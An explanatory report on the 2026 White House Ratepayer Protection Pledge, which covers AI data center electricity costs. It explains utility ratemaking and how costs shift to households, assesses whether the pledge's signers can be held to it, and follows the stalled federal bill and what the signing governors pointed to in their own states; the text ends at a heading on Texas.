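# Governors and data center operators in the White House AI power cost pledge of July 2026

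## How data center power costs can reach household bills

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a voluntary White House document whose signers promise that data centers, not households, will pay for the electricity that artificial intelligence needs. Seven technology companies signed it on 4 March 2026. On 23 July 2026 the White House expanded it to include state governors, electric utilities and data center developers, which build data centers and often run them for tenants. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility's regulated electricity rates, in this debate mostly households and small businesses.

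A data center is a building full of computer servers and the equipment that cools them. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, cites a Department of Energy estimate that data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, with a projection of 9.5% to 15.3% for 2030. Growth on that scale requires new power plants and power lines. Who pays for them depends on how US utilities set their prices.

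### What a household bill pays for

A household electricity bill covers generating power, carrying it long distances over high-voltage transmission lines, and delivering it to the house over low-voltage distribution lines. The American Public Power Association puts the average split at roughly 58% for generation, 13% for transmission and 29% for distribution, though it varies by utility.

Households also pay about twice as much per kilowatt-hour as factories do. The average price in 2025 was 17.30 cents for residential customers and 8.62 cents for industrial ones, according to *Factors affecting electricity prices*, a guide from the federal Energy Information Administration. Supplying a factory costs less per unit because it takes large amounts of power at high voltage and needs little local wiring, while a utility has to run poles and wires down every residential street. The price gap alone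 therefore does not show that households subsidize industry.

In the early 1900s, states gave each utility the sole right to sell electricity in its territory. In exchange, the utility had to serve everyone and submit its rates to a state regulator, the utility commission. Many states later opened power generation to competition, so wholesale markets now largely set the price of the power itself. Monopolies still own most of the transmission and distribution wires.

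A commission begins by working out how much money the utility may collect in a year, its revenue requirement. NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a manual from the national association of state utility commissioners, gives the standard formula, which in words is:

*revenue requirement = (allowed rate of return × rate base) + operating and maintenance costs + depreciation + taxes*

The rate base is what the utility originally spent on the plant now in service, minus the depreciation customers have already paid. When a utility finishes a new line, the line's cost enters the rate base. Customers repay that cost through yearly depreciation charges, and they also pay a return on whatever they have not yet repaid. Utilities recover such investments over the equipment's useful life, which is decades according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Energy Affordability*, so a line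 that enters service in 2026 may still be on bills in the 2060s. The return is the utility's profit, so the utility has a financial reason to build.

The commission then has to divide the revenue requirement among classes of customers, typically residential, commercial and industrial. It usually starts from a study that the utility submits. In the study, the utility sorts its costs by function (generation, transmission, distribution, billing), then by whether they depend on energy use, peak demand or the number of customers, and finally assigns them to the classes. NARUC calls this division a zero-sum game. If the commission assigns 30% to households and 40% to commercial customers, industrial customers have to pay the remaining 30%.

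Under the guiding principle of cost causation, each customer class should pay roughly what it costs to serve, but this leaves a lot of room for argument. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025), a Harvard study of nearly 50 commission proceedings on data center rates, quotes an economist on the "notorious disagreements" among experts about how to allocate costs, and adds that courts seldom overturn a commission's choice. Industrial customers can afford lawyers and analysts to argue for a smaller share of the costs, and everyone else has to rely on the utility's accounting records. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states and voters elect them in ten, and either kind of commissioner may feel political pressure to favor one class or to approve a large project that the governor has already announced.

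### The cost shift

A cost shift occurs when one group of customers causes a cost and another group pays it through its bills. Suppose, as an invented example, that a utility spends $400 million on a transmission upgrade to connect one large data center. With a 7% return ($28 million), depreciation over 40 years ($10 million) and $2 million for upkeep and taxes, the upgrade costs $40 million a year at first. If the commission assigns 40% of transmission costs to households, and the utility serves one million of them, households pay $16 million a year, or $16 each. Businesses and industry, including the data center, pay the other $24 million.

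If the utility charges the data center directly for new equipment, households pay nothing for it. The utility can do this by having the data center pay for construction in advance, which regulators call a contribution in aid of construction. Commissions usually leave equipment funded this way out of the rate base, so other customers don't pay for its depreciation or a return on it.

The example leaves out the revenue from the data center. A utility has large fixed costs, and a big new customer helps to cover them. If the data center paid the utility more than $40 million a year beyond the cost of the power it used, other customers as a group would be better off, even with the upgrade in the rate base. Lawson and colleagues write that regulators may lower rates when sales rise and revenue exceeds costs. A new data center therefore does not necessarily raise anyone's bill. *Understanding the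 Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, concluded that the quantitative studies so far had found no systematic cost shifting. It also warned that most of these studies are backward-looking, that many rely on correlation, and that some risk remains.

Data center power costs can shift to households in two main ways. One is through shared grid upgrades. The clearest example is from PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. In December 2023, PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, which it attributed to the retirement of existing power plants and "unprecedented data center load growth," mostly in Virginia. As Martin and Peskoe recount, PJM divided half of the cost among the region's utilities by their share of regional demand, and the other half by a computer simulation of which utilities would benefit. It assigned about half of the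 total cost to Virginia's utilities and about 10% to Maryland's.

State formulas then divide each utility's share among its customers. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities assign an average of 66% of transmission costs to residential customers, and the larger of Virginia's two investor-owned utilities assigns them more than half. Maryland households would therefore pay very roughly $330 million of the package, for projects needed in large part because of data centers in another state. The argument for PJM's formula is that new regional lines improve reliability and let cheaper power travel further, and PJM's simulation shows benefits for utilities well beyond Virginia. But PJM designed the formula for lines that serve the public broadly, and Martin and Peskoe doubt that it suits lines planned around a few very large customers.

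Costs can also shift within a single utility. In July 2024, Virginia's largest utility applied to build $23 million of infrastructure for one new data center. The commission's staff found that the project would probably not be needed yet without the data center's request. The utility proposed to recover the money through its ordinary transmission charges, about half of which households pay. Under the existing formula, households would bear part of the cost even if the data center received no discount.

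The other main route is stranded costs, which arise when a utility builds plants or lines for a customer who never arrives or leaves early. If the data center in the invented example closed after five years, $350 million of the upgrade would still be in the rate base. A commission could refuse to let the utility recover the full amount, because regulators generally allow only prudent costs and equipment that is "used and useful." However, Martin and Peskoe observe that rate regulation typically shields investors from such mistakes and leaves customers to pay for them.

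The risk is considerable because nobody knows how many of the planned data centers will be built. Developers may approach several utilities at once to see which can connect them soonest, so the same data center can appear in more than one forecast. American Electric Power's (AEP) Ohio utility reported that customers were interested in building 30 gigawatts of data centers, while AEP's whole multi-state system peaks at 35 gigawatts. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

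AEP's Ohio utility responded by proposing a large-load tariff, a set of published terms that applies only to very large customers. Data centers would have to commit to years of payments before receiving service. Neighboring utilities objected that this would protect AEP's customers but not theirs. PJM divides half the cost of new regional lines among utilities according to their share of demand. If AEP built lines for data centers that never opened, regional costs would rise but AEP's share of demand would not, and other utilities' customers would make up much of the difference.

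### Who decides

Authority over these costs is split between the federal government and the states. Under Part II of the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales (sales of electricity for resale), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legal Framework of the Federal Power Act* (2020). State agencies largely regulate retail sales and local distribution. FERC's authority over rates does not cover most of Texas, where the grid does not trade power with neighboring states.

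Household bills depend on both federal and state regulators. FERC approves what a utility may charge for transmission and how regional costs are divided among utilities. A state commission must let the utility collect that money from its customers, but it decides which customers pay. Maryland's regulators could not have refused Maryland's share of the PJM package, but they could have moved some of it from households to data centers. Martin and Peskoe find that commissions rarely order such changes. Data centers can also raise wholesale prices when power is scarce, including prices in capacity markets, the auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available at peak demand. FERC oversees those markets, and their prices affect retail bills.

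FERC restated this division in June 2026, when it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large customers. It committed to guarding against cost shifting among transmission customers and left cost shifting among retail customers to the states. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), FERC recognized that states retain authority over the terms of retail sales to large customers, who may sell to them, and siting and construction.

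The White House sets neither kind of rate. It has some influence over FERC because the energy secretary can propose rules to the commission, as happened in October 2025 with a proposal on large customers. But FERC generally acts independently of the secretary, and state commissions operate under state law.

### How the pledge began

President Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. He told Congress that many Americans feared AI data centers would unfairly drive up their electric bills. He said technology companies have "the obligation to provide for their own power needs" and suggested that they build their own power plants (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2026).

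Eight days later, on 4 March, executives came to the White House to sign the pledge. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Several are hyperscalers, technology companies that run computing on a global scale. In *Remarks During a Roundtable Discussion on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2026), Trump greets four FERC commissioners in the audience and says the companies would not be "taking from the grid."

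The document they signed is less sweeping than that. In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the companies agree to "build, bring, or buy" new power supply, pay for the delivery upgrades their data centers require, and negotiate separate rates that they will pay whether or not they use the power. They also make promises on local hiring and backup generation. Much of this assumes that data centers will stay connected to the grid, and most will. Buying from the local utility is still the most common arrangement, and Lawson and colleagues report that most developers prefer it.

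Trump issued a proclamation the same day, and the Federal Register published it on 9 March as Proclamation 11014, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) declares that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and describes the companies as guaranteeing that their data centers' energy needs would not increase household electricity costs. The proclamation did not change any utility's rates. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* notes that the pledge appears in no statute or regulation and predicts that state commissions will do most of the work of carrying it out.

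The companies that signed in March did not control everything that determines household bills. A signer could offer to pay for an upgrade, but a separate rate needs a utility's agreement and usually a commission's approval. Amazon and Google also could not decide how Maryland divides the cost of a regional transmission line. The signers lease some of their data center space from developers, who had signed nothing in March and who may arrange the power. When the Environmental Protection Agency hosted the July announcement, it presented the wider pledge as an extension to "the full chain of parties whose decisions determine what a family pays," meaning the utilities, the developers and the states (EPA 2026).

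## What governors and developers were asked to sign, and whether it binds them

News outlets reported the July expansion before the White House announced it. On 13 July 2026, *White House to rally utilities, data centers for AI power cost pledge* (Reuters) cited three people familiar with plans for an event where utilities, developers and governors would join the pledge. Two days later, *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* (Plautz, Colman and colleagues, 2026) reported that three Republican governors had already signed: Greg Gianforte of Montana, Mark Gordon of Wyoming and Mike Kehoe of Missouri. Officials in each state confirmed this. The White House declined to confirm it, though one of its officials said that "additional stakeholders also want to sign it."

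Trump announced the wider pledge at the Environmental Protection Agency's headquarters on 23 July, and the governors of Georgia, Idaho, Louisiana and Nebraska spoke in support. *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (Boak and Daly, 2026) quotes him telling the governors and executives, "You have to convince your community." He also said that household bills would fall, because data centers would generate more power than they needed and put the surplus into the grid. The pledge's signers, however, promise to protect consumers from price hikes caused by data centers, and to lower costs only "in the long term."

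The advocacy group Climate Power said that day that electricity prices had risen 18% on average since Trump took office, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright blamed the Biden administration for a rise of nearly 30%, according to States Newsroom's *GOP govs join Trump pledge designed to shield ratepayers* (2026). Neither figure shows how much of the increase came from data centers, the only part of the bill that the pledge addresses.

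### Who signed

Press totals differ mainly because reporters counted different groups. NOTUS's *Trump Expands His Ratepayer Pledge With Republican Governors, Utilities* gives the fullest breakdown: 55 utilities, 106 energy cooperatives (customer-owned utilities), 28 data center developers and 23 governors. That makes 212 new signers, which fits the "more than 200" in the White House's announcement, *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*.

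Without the governors, the total is 189, close to the "at least 187 companies" that Boak and Daly reported. That total probably explains the "nearly 200 stakeholders" in Merino (2026), *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge*. States Newsroom also wrote "nearly 200" but included governors, which doesn't fit the breakdown. Boak and Daly counted 27 developers and NOTUS counted 28, perhaps because companies were still joining.

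All 23 governors are Republicans. States Newsroom reported that only three Republican governors declined to sign: Ron DeSantis of Florida, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire and Phil Scott of Vermont. The EPA announcement also mentioned state legislators among the new participants, but the White House has not listed them as a group of signers.

By November the White House claimed more than 300 organizations on a web page titled *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs*. The total includes the seven companies that signed in March. The page labels 48 entries "Data Center," or 41 without those seven, up from 27 or 28 in July. More than four-fifths of the listed organizations are utilities, cooperatives or their associations.

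The list also has more entries than independent organizations. American Electric Power appears along with seven of its operating companies, including AEP Ohio and Kentucky Power. The national association of rural electric cooperatives appears along with many of its members.

### The five commitments

The White House wrote the pledge's five commitments in March for hyperscalers and AI companies. Each begins with what "companies will" do, but most depend on other people's decisions.

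The first is to build, bring or buy the new power that a company's data centers need, and to pay its full cost. A company with its own gas plant on site can do much of this alone, but one that buys from a monopoly utility needs the utility to add the supply and usually needs the commission to approve the arrangement. Jeff Dennis, executive director of the Electricity Customer Alliance, told NOTUS that utilities disagree about whether their customers may buy their own power in the market. Where state law gives the utility the sole right to sell electricity, the legislature may have to act first.

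The power must also come from "new or otherwise additive power plants," but the document does not define "additive." A contract that saves an old plant from closing might qualify. A company and a consumer advocate could easily disagree, though, about whether a particular contract does this or only diverts power from an existing plant, which would leave less for other customers.

Under the second commitment, companies pay for all the new delivery infrastructure their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs." If a substation serves a single site, the company can simply pay the utility to build it. Shared transmission lines are harder because FERC and the state commissions decide who pays for them. A company in Virginia, for example, cannot take over Maryland households' share of the cost of a regional line just by volunteering.

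The third commitment covers stranded costs. Companies agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and "relevant state governments," and to pay for the power and infrastructure built for them whether or not they use it. A company can offer those terms, but they take effect only if the utility agrees and, usually, the state utility commission approves. For most purposes, "state governments" here means the commission, and a governor is not normally a party to the contract.

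A company can carry out the fourth commitment, local hiring and training, without anyone's approval. That commitment has little to do with electricity bills, and the document doesn't specify a number of jobs or an amount of money.

Last, companies agree to coordinate with grid operators and, "whenever possible," to make their backup generators available when power is scarce. The companies own the generators, but the grid operator's rules determine how they can help, and air permits often limit how long diesel units may run. Using the generators could prevent a blackout, but it would not determine who pays for a new power plant or line.

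So the three commitments that most directly affect household bills are also the ones companies are least able to keep on their own. This is the best argument for the July expansion, since the utilities that file rates and the governors who can change state law did not take part in March.

### What the governors signed

The governors' names appear beneath an addendum to the pledge document, in which they promise to implement the pledge's principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions." That means using the powers they have, not building power plants or paying for transmission lines.

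A governor can propose a law that makes data centers pay for grid upgrades, and can veto one that shields them from the cost. In most states the governor appoints utility commissioners, though usually for fixed terms, so a new governor may wait years to appoint a majority. Governors can also direct the agencies they control, such as an energy office or a department that recruits new businesses.

The commission sets electricity rates after a formal proceeding, based on the evidence before it, and none of this lets a governor set them instead. A governor who wants a different result generally has to persuade the commission, appoint different commissioners or change the law.

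Ten of the 23 governors who signed do not ordinarily choose their states' commissioners, so they lack the most direct form of influence over rates. Voters elect commissioners in ten states, and the governors of nine of them signed: Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota. The tenth governor is South Carolina's, where the legislature elects the commission. These governors can still fill occasional vacancies and seek legislation.

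The addendum's qualifying phrase is reasonable, because no governor can honestly promise what the law leaves to someone else to decide. But it also makes the promise very hard to break. If one governor pushes through a law that makes data centers pay for their upgrades, and another does nothing and says that rates are up to the commission, both could claim to have done everything possible in their positions. The addendum lists no actions and sets no deadline by which to judge them.

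The addendum commits the governors to protecting ratepayers "while developing the infrastructure needed to maintain America's economic and technological leadership." These two goals are often compatible, since a data center that pays its full costs does not harm other customers. They conflict when a developer threatens to take a project to a state with easier terms, and the addendum gives no guidance on which goal should then take priority.

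A governor's signature also does not bind a successor. Several signers, including Brian Kemp of Georgia and Mike DeWine of Ohio, reach their term limits in January 2027, while a data center approved in 2026 may need power for decades.

### What the developers signed

Which text the developers signed is less clear. The White House describes the five commitments as the ones "companies make when they sign," and the EPA announcement says signing companies commit to pay the full cost of their power "no matter what." That suggests the developers accepted the same terms as Amazon and Google. But the White House's copy of the document with the addendum carries only the governors' names, and the addendum's phrase "our respective positions" would fit a developer or a utility equally well.

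A developer would have to pay all the delivery costs of its data centers under the five commitments, but under the addendum it would only have to promote that result as far as its position allows. A developer might say that its tenant controls the power contract, and the published documents don't settle whether that would limit its obligation.

Even if the developers did sign the five commitments, the wording does not fit them well. The document calls on "leading U.S. hyperscalers and AI companies" to cover "their new energy demands." When Microsoft leases a building from a developer, Microsoft's servers create the demand, but the developer may have applied for the grid connection and may hold the utility account. If both companies have signed, the document does not specify which one pays. A utility would want that settled in a contract before ordering equipment.

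### What the 80% figure counts

The White House announced in July that the pledge "now covers 80% of all power delivered to U.S ..." and protects 263 million Americans when a data center is built nearby. The announcement does not explain how either number was calculated.

The figures of about 80% of the country's electricity and about 263 million people most likely refer to the signing utilities and cooperatives, because governors and developers mostly do not deliver power. The 23 states whose governors signed have roughly 120 million residents, so even if the White House counted all of them, more than half of the 263 million people live in states whose governors did not sign. These include Pacific Gas & Electric's customers in California.

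The figures also stayed the same between July and November, although the White House's count of signers grew by dozens. The new signers may be too small to change the figures, since many are rural cooperatives, or nobody may have recalculated them.

More importantly, a household counted as covered because its utility signed the pledge is not yet protected. The pledge affects its rates only after the utility files new terms and the commission, or whoever else sets its rates, approves them. Until then, a new data center in the area connects under the existing rules, and its owner may not have signed anything.

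The word "nearby" is also a problem because PJM spreads some costs across its whole region. A family far from any data center may pay more because of construction in another state, even if its utility has signed. A household whose utility has not signed, however, may already have strong protection under a state law or tariff.

The 80% figure is best read as a measure of how many people could benefit if the signers follow through, not of how many have benefited so far.

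### Can anyone enforce it?

Critics doubt that the signers will have to follow through. Their case rests on four features of the pledge.

The pledge is voluntary, and signing it creates no regulatory duty. Even the promise to negotiate separate rates includes the word "voluntarily." A signer could withdraw, or stay on the White House's list without changing anything.

Second, the pledge has no agreed measure of success. A company promises to pay the "full cost" of its power and infrastructure, but experts disagree about how to calculate that cost when many customers share the same grid, and the pledge does not choose a method. It also sets no baseline for judging whether consumers' costs have gone down "in the long term," so a signer could cite almost any calculation that favored it.

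Third, nobody is responsible for checking compliance. The document does not name an auditor, and signers do not have to publish their contracts or report what they have paid. State commissions examine costs, but they apply state law and their own precedents, and they have no duty to tell the White House whether a company has kept the pledge.

The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it, such as a fine or a refund to households. A company that breaks it may get some bad publicity, and a governor may hear complaints from voters.

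A commission-approved contract or tariff could supply all four missing elements by binding the customer, specifying the charges, giving regulators something to review and requiring payment if the customer leaves. This is why Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, proposed such contracts as the test of the pledge. In February, before anyone had signed, he told the Reuters reporters Renshaw and Kearney that the pledge was "meaningless" until utilities file contracts with state and federal regulators that assign data centers all the costs of serving them.

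The test is hard to meet, mainly because of the word "all." A contract might cover a new substation and a minimum monthly payment but still leave other customers paying part of the cost of a regional transmission line. Peskoe expected the test to be especially hard to meet in PJM, because utilities there were already spending tens of billions of dollars on projects to supply data centers and would spread the cost across 13 states.

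Dennis was more hopeful about the July expansion. He told NOTUS that adding utilities and governors makes "a meaningful difference" to the pledge's ability to drive progress at the institutions that can "give teeth to it." Those institutions are mainly the commissions, which often work from what utilities propose. A utility that has publicly promised to protect households may find it harder to file a tariff that exposes them to higher costs, and a consumer advocate can quote the promise during the proceeding. This could change what utilities propose, though it would not enforce the pledge.

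On its November page, the White House acknowledges that skeptics, including *The Wall Street Journal*, questioned whether anyone could enforce the pledge when state regulators, buyers and sellers determine power prices. It claims in reply to have "commitments from every one of them."

This is partly right for buyers and sellers, since many large companies on both sides have signed. Some of the sellers set their own rates, because publicly owned utilities and many cooperatives answer to their own boards instead of a state commission. In Nebraska, where publicly owned utilities serve the whole state, the signers include the Omaha Public Power District and the Nebraska Public Power District. Such utilities could carry out much of the pledge by a board vote.

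The claim doesn't hold for state regulators, because state utility commissions are not among the White House's four groups of signers: governors, hyperscalers and AI companies, utilities and cooperatives, and developers. A commission could hardly promise how it would rule in a case it had not yet heard. A governor's signature is not a substitute for a commission's, especially in states where voters elect the commissioners.

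In its July announcement, the White House also lists agreements or projects in seven states as evidence that the pledge is "already delivering real relief." Several of these are contracts between a utility and a named technology company, which is the kind of evidence Peskoe asked for. But according to the Louisiana entry, Meta will pay all the costs "to connect" its data center, a narrower commitment than paying all the costs of serving it. In the Georgia entry, the White House describes a rate freeze and savings but does not name a data center contract.

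The list also does not show that the pledge produced any of these arrangements. The seven states include Michigan and Wisconsin, whose governors did not sign. A utility and a data center company can reach an agreement for their own reasons, with or without a governor's promise. Crediting the pledge would require knowing what they would have agreed to without it, and the announcement does not include that information.

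### The attempt to write it into law

Congress considered the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), which would turn part of the pledge into a federal standard. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, sponsored the bill. Evans said at the committee session in July that it "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge," Broadband Breakfast reported. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) approved it 52 to 0 on 21 July, two days before the event at the EPA.

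The bill would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, known as PURPA. Through that law, Congress gives state commissions a list of standards to consider when they regulate utilities. The committee's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), would add a standard with two main parts:

- A utility would have to design a large customer's rate to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it, even if the customer later left.
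- Before building the upgrade, the utility would have to obtain financial assurances or contributions from the customer to cover the cost.

The standard would apply to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site if they requested or signed a power contract after the law took effect. It would not cover data centers with existing contracts unless they sought new ones, nor would it cover a series of 60-megawatt buildings at separate sites. An earlier version also covered other large electricity users, but the committee narrowed it to data centers over the industry's objection.

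This standard is much more precise than the pledge. A commission applying "incremental cost" would look at what the utility spends because of the new customer, and the text expressly covers a customer that leaves early. A utility and a data center could still disagree about whether an upgrade was "necessary to serve" the data center or would have been needed anyway. The standard also leaves out the pledge's commitments on new power supply, local jobs and backup generators. A data center could meet it without bringing any power of its own, provided it paid for the upgrades.

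The larger limitation is that no state would have to adopt the standard. Each commission would have one year to begin considering it or schedule a hearing, and two years to reach a decision, and could reject the standard. Utilities that set their own rates would face the same deadlines. The office of Rep. Gabe Evans describes the bill as proposing standards that state regulators "could enforce." Brett Guthrie, the committee's chairman, was less careful, saying in its announcement that the bill "will ensure that data centers pay their own way."

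The softer approach has a legal reason. Under current law, Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates, according to Gold (2026) in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs*.

Many states might not even have to consider the standard. The committee's text exempts a utility if the state has already adopted a comparable standard for it, if regulators have held a proceeding on one, or if the legislature has voted on one. The last two exemptions apply whatever the outcome, so a state that rejected such a standard would not have to consider one again.

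The bill would therefore matter most in states that have not yet taken up the question, where it would start a public proceeding in which consumer advocates could present evidence and the commission would have to reach a decision. Elsewhere, its effect would be modest. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners concluded that the bill would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way as states adopt large-load tariffs (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026). Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner, considered the bill a useful show of bipartisan support but expected its direct effect to be limited (quoted in Roll Call, *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House*, 2026).

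The House passed the bill on 16 September by 417 votes to 3. The next day, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, blocked it. He argued that telling states to consider making data centers pay was not enough, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). He asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative instead, but Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, blocked that.

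Republicans tried again on 30 September, five weeks before the midterm elections. The vote to take up the bill was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed, with four Democrats in favor. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports that Majority Leader John Thune accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win in an election year, and that Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the bill "toothless." KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs* reports that Democrats favored their own bill, the GRID Savings Act, which would make large data centers pay the full cost of grid upgrades made for them.

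Schumer was right that the Ratepayer Protection Act would not make any data center pay, but blocking it left states that had never examined the question free to keep ignoring it. The bill remains stalled and will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate takes it up before then.

Congress has meanwhile passed another bill that touches on the same costs. On the day of the failed vote, senators from both parties announced a deal to speed up permits for energy projects. Heinrich, one of the negotiators, said it would ensure that data centers "pay their fair share of the grid upgrades they require" (Daly, 2026, *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals*). The Senate approved the bill in November. An Associated Press story published by MPR News, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), described it in the headline as forcing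 data centers to pay for energy costs.

Congress gave final approval to the measure, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, at the start of December, according to *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026). On 2 December, *Congress Approves Bipartisan Energy Permitting Bill, Sends Measure to Trump* (Patel, 2026) reported that it had gone to Trump for signature.

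## What the signing governors pointed to in their own states

The governors' addendum lists no required actions, so signing it can mean different things. Some governors only endorsed the principle that data centers should cover their own costs, while others linked the pledge to an existing state policy. A governor could also respond with a new measure, such as an order to regulators or a bill.

Judging by the dates, most of what the governors pointed to in July was endorsement or existing policy. A rule that a commission adopted in 2025 can't have resulted from a pledge first signed in March 2026. Texas took the most new action, though regulators there had begun much of the work before Governor Greg Abbott signed.

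### What the governors said

Two of the four governors who spoke at the EPA event talked about projects in their own states. According to the Georgia Recorder, Brian Kemp of Georgia said the pledge would support nuclear power plants while keeping rates low. Jeff Landry of Louisiana said his state's deal with Meta would "save Louisiana $2.6 billion." The report of his remarks gives no period or baseline for that figure.

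The White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* collects written statements from five of the signers. Jim Pillen of Nebraska wrote that America would win "the AI war with China" without families bearing the electricity costs. Kemp and Landry also presented the pledge as part of a race the country had to win. Brad Little of Idaho was "honored" to celebrate the pledge, and Spencer Cox of Utah thanked Trump for "ensuring data centers are held accountable." The governors defended data center construction as much as they promised to protect households from it, and none of them announced a new state measure in these statements.

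Greg Gianforte of Montana signed before the event. In his announcement of 8 July, *Gov. Gianforte Signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge to Protect Montana Consumers* (Montana Governor's Office, 2026), he summarizes the companies' five commitments and says Montana is "proud to join," but he does not mention any Montana law, rule or tariff. Montana voters elect the utility commissioners, so Gianforte could not have promised a particular rate, but he could have proposed a bill.

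Little was a bit more specific the day after the event. In the Office of the Idaho Governor's *Gov. Little joins President Trump at White House* (2026), he set out three priorities: new energy-intensive developments should pay for the generation and transmission they require, communities should have a meaningful voice in proposals for large data centers, and the country should produce more reliable power. The first is close to the pledge's wording. Little did not say how Idaho would enforce it, but one safeguard is that Idaho Power's customers above 20 megawatts need a special contract, which the state commission reviews. Little appoints the commissioners, so he has more influence over such contracts than Gianforte has in Montana.

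Commissions have to decide which costs a large user has caused, and Maryland households came to owe part of the cost of PJM's new lines without any regulator breaking the law. Some in the industry would still say that the governors had nothing to add. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, claimed that "it is already the law in all 50 states" that commissions cannot offload a large user's costs onto households, as quoted in *DeWine Takes Action on Data Centers* (Downs, 2026). His claim is roughly right in principle, since rates everywhere are supposed to be reasonable.

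### Measures that came before the signatures

Georgia had one of the more concrete policies. In January 2025, its Public Service Commission adopted a rule for new customers that use more than 100 megawatts. The rule lets Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, require longer contracts and minimum bills from these customers and charge them for the transmission and distribution work their sites need. The commission can review the contracts.

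When Kemp wrote in July 2026 that "we're proving that in Georgia," the rule was already 18 months old. It lets the utility protect other customers but doesn't set the terms, so the result depends on what Georgia Power negotiates and what the commissioners accept. Georgians elect all five commissioners statewide, so Kemp's signature cannot commit them to using the rule strictly. In November 2025, voters replaced two Republican incumbents with Democrats after a campaign largely about power bills.

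Louisiana's commissioners are also elected. They approved the power plants for Meta's data center in August 2025, almost a year before Landry cited the Meta deal at the EPA. A governor can help recruit a company like Meta, but the commissioners decided whether the utility could build the plants and on what terms.

The governors of Utah and Missouri can claim more of the credit, because each had signed a relevant law. Utah's Senate Bill 132, which Cox signed in 2025, created a separate process for serving new customers of 100 megawatts or more. The process is meant to keep the cost of serving them from being passed on to existing customers. Cox thanked Trump for protecting ratepayers more than a year after Utah passed this law.

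Mike Kehoe signed Missouri's Senate Bill 4 in April 2025. The law requires large electric utilities to have separate rates for customers of 100 megawatts or more, designed to keep other customers from paying unjust costs of serving them. It also lets utilities charge customers for some new gas plants before the plants are finished, which consumer advocates opposed. Kehoe was also recruiting data centers. A photograph in *Kehoe among list of governors who sign ‘ratepayer pledge’ on data centers* (Shiner, 2026) shows him speaking about a Google project in High Hill, Missouri, two months before the White House announced that he had signed the pledge.

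The pledge changed little for Indiana Michigan Power, which has had commission-approved terms for very large customers since early 2025. When it signed in July, the company said it was "reaffirming the approach it is already taking." Indiana Governor Mike Braun signed amid strong local opposition. Bonilla Muñiz (2026), in *Indiana governor signs Trump data center ratepayer protection pledge*, reports that developers had proposed about five dozen large AI data centers in the state over two years, and that at least 17 of its 92 counties had temporary moratoriums. A moratorium can keep a data center out of a county, but it doesn't affect how a utility divides the costs of one in the next county.

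Oklahoma Gas & Electric linked the pledge to a tariff that regulators had not yet decided on, saying it would protect customers "as outlined in OG&E's proposed large-load tariff." The company had proposed the tariff before it signed the pledge.

The older policies still have value. A 2025 law, for example, protects Missouri households more than the 2026 pledge does. The pledge did not create that protection, because the law came first.

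### Ohio's pause on tax exemptions

In late May 2026, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine announced a pause in considering new tax exemptions for data centers, Downs reports. Ohio has about 200 data centers, the sixth most of any state. When he signed the pledge in July, DeWine said that the state must ensure "economic development is achieved without shifting costs onto the people we serve."

The pause concerns a different cost from the one in the pledge. A tax exemption makes a data center cheaper to build or equip but reduces state or local revenue. Residents may bear that cost through other taxes or reduced services, but not through their electricity bills. Ending an exemption also would not change who pays for a substation. Ohio relies for that on its commission, whose members the governor appoints, and on tariffs such as the one the commission approved for AEP Ohio in July 2025.

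DeWine also paused the exemptions two months before the White House announced his signature, and the pause applies only to new ones. He had the authority to make that decision, but it is weak evidence that the pledge changed Ohio's policy.

### Abbott's directive in Texas

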